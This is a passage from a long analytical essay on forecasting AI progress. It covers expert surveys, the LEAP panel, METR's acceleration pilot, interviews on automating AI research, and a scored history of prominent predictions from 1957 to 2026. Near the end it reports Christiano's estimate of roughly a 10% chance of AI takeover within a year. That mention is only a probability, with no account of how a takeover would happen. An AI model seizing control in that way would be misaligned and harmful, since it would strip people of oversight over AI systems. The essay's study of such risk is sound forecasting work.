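The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at more than 60 years in all three rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating when machines could do every job, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first probably leads people to give a later date.

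In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate in a straight line put human-level performance 19 years away, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI question and 93 for the question about occupations.

The surveys include a question close to an SAR, since AI researcher was one of the four occupations. That occupation was the only one whose predicted date of full automation moved earlier between 2016 and 2023.

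### Who expects an explosive loop

Grace and colleagues also described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Their answers to more specific questions were cautious. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than humans at every profession. For 30 years after HLMI, the medians were 80% and 60%. Only the 60% figure had changed since 2016. So although researchers now expected HLMI much sooner, they did not expect a faster takeoff from it than before. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of both an SAR and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)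 within about a year would seem fast to many of them, although it starts from an earlier milestone.

Interviews can show the reasoning behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and the rest of the industry.

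Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of AI research. One company researcher thought that a model excellent at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". The 2026 experiments give some reason to doubt that coding skill carries over to research so easily. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers.

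The interviewees' predictions diverged after that point. Nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but they disagreed greatly on when it might happen and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, and the two people who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were both academics.

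We can't infer from this sample how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and recruited ten through contacts and recommendations. Researchers who consider the idea a distraction were less likely to be on the list or to spend an hour discussing it. The split between academics and company staff is more informative, because both groups were selected in a similar way.

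Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for internal use, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that a public release would help competitors. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, which a company might prefer to use for its own research. Ten gave reasons for release, saying that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. If companies do keep these models internal, forecasters who rely on released models will be late to detect an SAR.

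### A pilot on threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters directly about acceleration. Superforecasters are generalists who have either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or been highly accurate on the public site Good Judgment Open.

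The question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The last period that could qualify covers 2027 and 2028, so this is now a two-year forecast.

"Three times faster" is a very demanding condition if algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, and both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, with a fourfold gain from physical computing power and a 2.5-fold gain from better algorithms. Fitting six years of that growth, a factor of a million, into two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year. If physical computing power still grew fourfold a year, the gain from algorithms would have to rise from 2.5-fold to 250-fold a year, which is six times the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

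The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked how those figures would change if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

In METR's interpretation, such a result would settle most of the disagreement, but nearly all the change in the forecasts came from the superforecasters. A consistent person who gave the experts' two figures must have either thought the result almost certain or thought it had little bearing on acceleration. Similarly, a superforecaster who gave 8% overall and 18% after the result can't have thought the result more than 44% likely, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%.

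Seeing AI master day-long tasks would have changed the experts' and superforecasters' predictions very little, because many of them already expected this by 2027. If an expert panel had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would have considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would have remained much more sceptical.

The pilot had only 18 participants, so one or two different recruits could have moved either median. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that its experts do not represent AI researchers in general. Participants' answers to some questions also differed by several orders of magnitude. The later estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace is not a direct test of the pilot's forecasts, since it concerns benchmark scores and a more recent baseline. Still, METR would not have been surprised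 by a threefold pace on that measure, which is hard to reconcile with a chance as low as 8%.

### A standing panel

When one-off surveys give different results, it is unclear whether experts changed their minds or the surveys reached different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. They include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and the panel also has separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. The institute launched the panel in June 2025 and has run a new round, or "wave", roughly every month since. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the first three waves, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

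The widely quoted median of 2050 for AGI comes from experts surveyed in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median, 2047, and the same 80% chance of AGI this century as the experts.

In the same wave, panellists also made forecasts that can be checked much sooner. They estimated the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 and the year in which it would reach eight hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so each group's forecasts imply a doubling time.

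| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time until the end of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Implied doubling time after that | 39 months | 20 months | 93 months |

(The last row counts to the end of the year named, so it gives the slowest pace consistent with each median.)

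All three groups expected progress to follow the long-run trend for the rest of 2026 and then slow sharply. They may have had reasons, such as limits on chips or money, but no group's median was consistent with even a few more years of the trend METR had measured since 2019. People may also think more carefully about a date eight months away than about one four years away. Combining medians from separate questions is imprecise, because the median respondent may differ between questions, but that could hardly explain the difference between seven months and 39.

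The forecast for 2026 was in doubt before the survey had closed. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, about five times as long. By November, the best models had reached a 50% horizon of a working week. If the same ratio applies to them, their 80% horizon is already close to eight hours. If the drop from the 50% to the 80% horizon is as steep as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, their 80% horizon is about four hours.

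The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the results of Wave 4, conducted in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where earlier models had each solved one. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, well above the panel's median.

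In that wave, experts tended to predict more progress than superforecasters wherever the two groups differed. By wave 8, the superforecasters predicted earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

Panellists have also estimated the chance of government restrictions on AI releases, which could delay an SAR. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them. Restricting a release would not necessarily slow research inside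 a company, but it would be a step towards the kind of intervention that the AI Futures Project assumes will not happen in its forecasts.

### The scenario question

LEAP's most quoted early finding answered a different question from the one readers had in mind. The first wave described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, including a "slow" scenario in which AI is a useful assistant and a "rapid" one in which it outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch announcement, said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

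LEAP panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They did not estimate the probability of each scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the two estimates can differ even for a perfectly logical respondent.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. So the same belief can produce 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

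Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal thinks many others probably did too. If so, nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that a forecast of the panel's votes can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also argued that a panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any individual's, and that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepts the last point, and suggests asking for the probability directly and asking about the vote separately.

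A commenter on titotal's essay also objected that the slow scenario is itself ambitious, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no lower option, and labeling so much progress "slow" might lead people to raise their other estimates.

The AGI question in wave 8 avoided the worst of this confusion because it asked for the probability that a majority of panellists would agree, and for a year. The answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. For example, someone should answer 2040 if they expect AGI in 2035 but think most panellists will take five years to acknowledge it.

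### Public forecasting sites

Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. For its best-known AGI question, a single system counts as AGI if it can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

Progress in robotics may therefore determine the AGI date. In December 2025, the commenter on titotal's essay noted that Metaculus users gave a median forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot. A forecaster could accept that estimate, expect an SAR in 2027 and still answer the AGI question with a date in the 2030s, so a Metaculus community forecast for AGI can't confirm or contradict a two-year forecast about AI research.

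### Why the groups disagree

People who follow AI most closely tend to give the earliest dates, but they are also the most likely to have chosen the subject because they expected it to matter soon. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast among participants in its 2025 survey was 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these participants, roughly, as junior AI professionals who think advanced AI might have horrible consequences. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

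That group's median is 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. Some of the difference comes from definitions, since LEAP also requires AGI to be on sale at a limited price and to convince a majority of panellists. If companies keep their best models to themselves, as half of the interviewees with a clear view expected, AI could meet the skill requirement years before it meets the rest of LEAP's definition. LEAP also recruits economists and policy researchers, whose work gives them more reason to think about what slows a technology down than to follow each new model.

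Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same fact. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, notes that some people see the use of AI in AI research as the start of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see it as just a new set of tools in work that humans still direct. More data on how much code AI writes won't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the amount to rise.

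Superforecasters and experts also disagree partly because superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. In METR's pilot, superforecasters gave less than a 0.5% chance to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the experts gave more than 18%. The gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI. Superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and expected people to intervene. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively.

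Base rates are well regarded in geopolitical forecasting, where superforecasters have stayed accurate for years. They are harder to apply to an SAR because the forecaster has to choose which past cases count as similar. The chance of an SAR arriving in any two years is tiny if the comparison is with past promises of human-level AI, but much larger if it is with software abilities that had recently doubled every few months.

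LEAP's experts also seem to expect smaller effects from powerful AI than the AI Futures Project does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists assumed that the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, comes true by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% recently, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Someone who expects 20 years of superhuman AI to add three percentage points to growth is unlikely to find an explosive research loop plausible.

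People who forecast AI progress have different incentives. The LEAP white paper reports that the leaders of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but these leaders have to raise money from investors who hope they are right. Their staff share some of that interest. Yet in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", 1,171 of them asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they only wanted to raise the value of their shares. LEAP panellists don't gain in the same way from predicting short timelines, but they have less direct knowledge of the work.

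All the forecasts in these surveys and panels were made before November 2026. LEAP's AGI forecasts are from the spring, and its wave 10 closed on 7 July. The panellists had not seen METR's assessment of Anthropic, the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The panel's past forecasts give some idea of how far this news might move it. In waves 1 and 8, nine months apart, the same people forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. Over roughly the same number of months in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward by years. If the panel responds to the autumn's news as gradually as it did to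 news between those waves, its median for AGI will stay decades away, and only the presence or absence of an SAR in December 2027 will show which group was reading the evidence better.

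## Confident short-range predictions by prominent people, 1957 to 2026

Sceptics of short AI timelines often point out that famous people have been predicting the imminent arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of those predictions failed outright, some came true decades late, and Marvin Minsky may never have made the best-known one. Sceptics have also made confident predictions that proved wrong, though fewer people collect them.

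### The first deadlines

In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made four predictions, which he and Allen Newell published the following year. One was that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred computers. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in the same period. As evidence, Simon cited recent progress in which one computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and a third composed music. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the text.

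In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997, in a match Hoekenga describes in *Mind over Machine*. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* recounts that Simon noted he had been off by a factor of four, since it took 40 years instead of ten. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, but if only a famous problem counts, the date is 2026, 59 years after the deadline.

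In an exchange of emails (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right about what computers would eventually do but wrong about when, and a short-range forecast is meant to get the timing right.

Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to a 1965 book, which makes the deadline 1985, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960, which makes it 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind, because the same passage expects people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But that advantage was economic, and Simon made no such exceptions in his claim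 about what machines would be technically capable of. That claim was false at either deadline and is still false.

The statistician I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion is still used, kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date of the explosion itself, 16 years away. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years away and so slightly more distant than his 1959 goal had been when he made that guess.

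The most quoted prediction of the period comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article in which Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser cites a scientist on the robot project who said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Boys Who Cried AI still lists the remark as a failed prediction, due in 1978.

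Minsky did make a similar mistake in print. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

Most researchers in his field were less optimistic than its spokesmen. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, only 27% expected a computer with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years. Another 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

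### What Armstrong and Sotala found

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away, since more than a third of the dated predictions put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. All three of Good's dates fall in that range. Predictions that far ahead can still interest an audience, but nobody can check them soon.

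They also tested whether forecasters tend to expect AI just before their own deaths, and found no sign of it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same data, reports almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017), whereas older forecasters would give shorter waits if this tendency existed.

Armstrong and Sotala also wrongly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was useless in this field. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, one of the groups compared mixed experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who listened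 to experts.

In an edited version of the data, different groups give different answers. For example, researchers who work specifically on AGI expect it sooner than other AI researchers do. The correction shows that this dataset never proved that experts don't predict better. It leaves open whether they do, because AI Impacts did not repeat the comparison with a proper classification.

The collection also came from a narrow set of people, so a different search might have found a different pattern. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which commissioned the collection, had close ties to the futurists.

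The joke doesn't directly apply to a forecast of an SAR in 2027, which falls well outside the 15–25-year cluster. Good's receding dates are the more useful warning. If the AI Futures Project forecasts in late 2028 that an SAR will arrive in 2029 or 2030, its date will have started to recede too.

### Recent claims with deadlines of one to five years

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He was wrong, even though the prediction fell within the range he was normally willing to forecast. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, from the same year, quotes his refusal to say anything about the world more than five years ahead.

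AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is strong evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists. A hospital that had followed it in 2016 would have made today's shortage worse. The growth is weaker evidence against his claim that software would read scans better than people, because software could do that without doing the rest of a radiologist's job. Hinton's mistake was partly to treat reading scans as the whole job.

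In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. He didn't specify a test, but the prediction would pass few reasonable ones. Almost a year after the deadline, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger grades the 90% claim as missed, and for the world's software as a whole it was. Amodei later argued that it had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but the original remark was not limited to one company. The narrower version did spread. In the spring of 2026, Clark, in *Import AI 455*, observed that most people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. (The people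 he meets are hardly typical programmers.)

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss too, although "might" is hard to score. If Altman meant 50%, his Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a coin toss. By August 2026, agents had joined the workforce at OpenAI, where by Jungco's account they did about three days of work for every day a researcher worked. Most companies, however, had not yet noticed a change in productivity.

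| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | True 30 years late |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Failed, and still untrue |
| Hinton: deep learning beats radiologists | 2021 | Failed as a reason to stop training them |
| Musk: AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Failed in general, true late around the AI companies |
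| Altman: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | True late inside OpenAI, not yet across the economy |

### Predictions that AI would not do something

Sceptics' predictions seldom have deadlines, but AI has proved several of them wrong. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program would need general intelligence to beat anyone at chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess.

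In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because no text explains this. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly fourteen months later. LeCun's broader view, that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, is still in dispute.

The clearest case in mathematics is a disagreement between Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both worried about AI, but they gave different odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8%. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

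AI Forecast Ledger records this as a hit for Yudkowsky, the only hit among its five settled forecasts. But he had said only "at least 16%", so he too had thought the result unlikely, or at least had not committed himself to a higher probability. At those figures, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than a coin toss. Sorting forecasts into "hit" and "missed" hides how bad both were and how little they differed.

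For coding, the best counterpart to Amodei and Altman is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work" and that it would take about a decade before one could serve as an employee or intern. He said he still wrote about 80% of his code without agents that November, but left about 80% of it to them in December. About nine years of his forecast remain, and his standard required much more than coding, including the ability to keep learning on the job. Still, someone who heard "a decade" would not have expected him to hand most of his coding to agents within two months.

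Test designers have also often underestimated AI. When SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software problems, appeared in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of them. Clark reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose from about 21.5% on its hardest tasks in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared it solved. None of the designers had named a date, so these are not strictly failed forecasts, but they show that a low score is weak support for a claim that AI cannot do something.

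Some sceptics were right about the deadlines they chose. In mid-2025, Marcus doubted in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI companies' agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of that year. METR's account of Anthropic supports him, since in it AI is responsible for most of the speed-up only by October 2026. But his doubt was out of date within about a year and a half, so a reader who treated it as a forecast for 2026 would have been wrong.

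### OpenAI's research intern

In a widely reported claim in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it "plausible" to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI judged its own success, having chosen both the target and the test. OpenAI's definition of such an intern includes tasks of a few days, but only well-defined ones done "under human direction". Noam Brown, a senior member of OpenAI's staff, told The Information in July that he would already choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

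OpenAI's own figures are less impressive when agents must work alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, compared with 23% and 13% in March. If October's success rate kept falling at the same rate with each doubling of task length, on an S-shaped curve like METR's, agents would complete only about 17% of three-day tasks on their own.

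That doesn't refute OpenAI, because an intern who works "under human direction" is allowed some help. It does mean that the verdict depends on a phrase the company wrote for itself. A stricter test, in which agents must complete at least half of three-day tasks unaided, would have failed in September. If the improvement since March continues at the same rate, agents would pass it in about July 2027, ten months late. (This extrapolates from two task lengths and two dates, so it is only a rough guide.)

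### Claims still open

Several other claims come due over the next two years. Few of them include a test, so the table suggests one for each.

| Claim | Due | A way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | About March 2027 | Scientists in several fields compare its work with leading experts' work without knowing which is which |
| Christiano: one chance in three of superintelligence | 16 November 2027 | An AI is much better than people at almost everything; void if companies slow down |
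| State of AI Report: "AGI 2027" | End of 2027 | Needs a definition first |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | It chooses its own questions, and outside reviewers accept the resulting papers |
| Clark: at least 60% for AI research without people | End of 2028 | A model trains a better successor with no human help |
| Mowshowitz: surprising if nothing close to an SAR exists | End of 2028 | A leading company stops relying on people to direct its research |
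| LeCun: human-level AI takes several years "if not a decade" | About 2034 | HLMI, as academic surveys define it |

In a letter to the American government dated 6 March 2025, which Sarma and colleagues cite, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses a computer as a remote worker would, works alone for hours, days or even weeks, and can control laboratory equipment. By November 2026 AI had met part of this description. It had solved famous problems in mathematics, and the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week. But the description covers most disciplines, not only mathematics, and AI would have to improve a great deal in about four months to meet it in full by early 2027.

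The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Musk's standard is loose enough that the prediction could be declared correct at any time. By the LEAP panel's standard it will probably fail, if only because a majority of panellists must agree. Readers would do better to ask for a definition before January 2028, when everyone will have a reason to prefer one over another.

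OpenAI's automated researcher is a much harder target than its intern. Fortune describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas the intern gets its questions from people. The same extrapolation as before suggests that by March 2028, agents will complete about half of month-long, well-defined tasks unaided. They could reach that level and still fall short of OpenAI's target, because such tasks measure how well agents answer other people's questions. A fair trial might follow the one in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers, with two changes. The agents would also choose the questions, and reviewers would not know which papers came from AI.

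Clark's definition is "no-human-involved" research and development, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. The word "plausibly" makes the claim hard to score, because a company could have such a system and never let it try. Clark doesn't expect it in 2026. If the chance is the same in each of the next two years, 60% by the end of 2028 implies about 37% in 2027, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. That is close to Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% for an SAR in 2027, and well below the AI Futures Project's "likely". Clark bases the forecast on public information, and argues that most AI research is patient engineering, which AI can already do, and that a system could improve itself without radical new ideas, though more slowly. He also expects a proof of concept with a smaller model first, within a year or two. If 2027 ends without one, his 60% will look too high a year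 before the deadline.

Christiano, who had thought gold at the Olympiad unlikely, now gives one of the shortest forecasts. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development does not slow. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but spoke as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to METR's assessment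 of Anthropic.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027, so its absence then would not prove him wrong, though many people will say it does. Its absence would favour a sceptic who gave 1% over Christiano by only 1.5 to one, whereas its arrival would favour Christiano by 33 to one. His forecast applies only if there is no substantial slowdown, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, so the forecast may never be tested.

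### How people collect failures

AI Forecast Ledger found that one of five settled forecasts came true. That 20% rate is not a reliable estimate of a new forecast's chances, because the site chooses what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. People are also more likely to remember a bold claim that failed than a cautious one that succeeded.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. If a share p of all forecasts come true, and failures are k times as likely to end up on a list, the share of true forecasts on the list is

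p ÷ (p + k(1 − p)).

Suppose 20% of the forecasts on a list came true. If failures were five times as likely to be listed as successes (k = 5), we would expect about 56% of all forecasts to have come true. If both were equally likely to be listed (k = 1), we would expect 20%. Nobody has measured k, and five forecasts are too few to measure anything else. An archive that accepts only failures has an infinite k, so we can't use it to estimate how often forecasters succeed.

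AI Impacts found that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser suspects a similar bias in the 1960s, when sceptical AI scientists may have had less reason to write about timelines. A collection of old quotations therefore overstates how optimistic the field was. It may also make sceptics look wiser than they were, because their wrong predictions were sometimes too vague to grade. For example, Andrew Ng's remark that killer robots might be hundreds of years away, which appears in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016), can hardly be marked right or wrong in our lifetimes.

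Some early forecasts have aged well without becoming famous. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI with a mean of 2028. He also expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It is debatable whether anything from 2019 qualifies, since GPT-3 arrived a few months too late. But his main forecast looks far better in 2026 than most expert opinion of the time, so a collection of failed predictions would have no reason to include it.

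### Whether old failures count against new forecasts

Mowshowitz writes of AI timelines that "past predictive failures are not what is important", and that what matters is what happens next. This is partly right, because Simon had a few demonstrations and an impression of rapid progress, while forecasters in 2026 have years of measurements and systems that already do useful research work. Simon's error is little evidence about whether METR measured Anthropic's progress correctly.

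Early AI researchers believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. Hofstadter, though sceptical about chess machines, made much the same assumption when he supposed that a champion would need general intelligence. Both wrongly expected one impressive skill to come with all the others. By 1982, according to a magazine article that Muehlhauser quotes, people in the field called this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

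Christiano makes a similar inference from recent mathematics, going from excellence at proofs to superiority at almost everything. But a chess program could only play chess, while today's general-purpose models also write code, run experiments and hold conversations, so success in one area is better evidence about the others than it was in 1957. In the 2026 experiments, however, agents were still much worse at judging their own research than at tasks with a clear answer, so a milder form of the old mistake, inferring broad ability from one skill, remains possible.

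Amodei's and Altman's 2025 predictions are more relevant to current forecasts than any from the 1960s, because they were based on similar evidence about the same kind of AI. Both men predicted developments that did happen, but later than they expected. Altman predicted that agents would change how companies work within 12 months, and at OpenAI this took about 19. Amodei predicted that AI would write nearly all code within six months, and around the AI companies this took perhaps 14. The waits were 1.6 and 2.3 times as long as predicted, compared with four times for the chess prediction.

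Lifland and colleagues allowed about 14 months, from early November 2026 to the end of 2027, for an SAR. If their forecast is too early by the same proportions, an SAR will arrive between September 2028 and the summer of 2029. This correction rests on only two cases and leaves out Musk's prediction, which has not come true. It also counts success inside a few companies, which makes the forecasters look more accurate, though an SAR would appear there first.

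## How forecasts made since 2022 have scored

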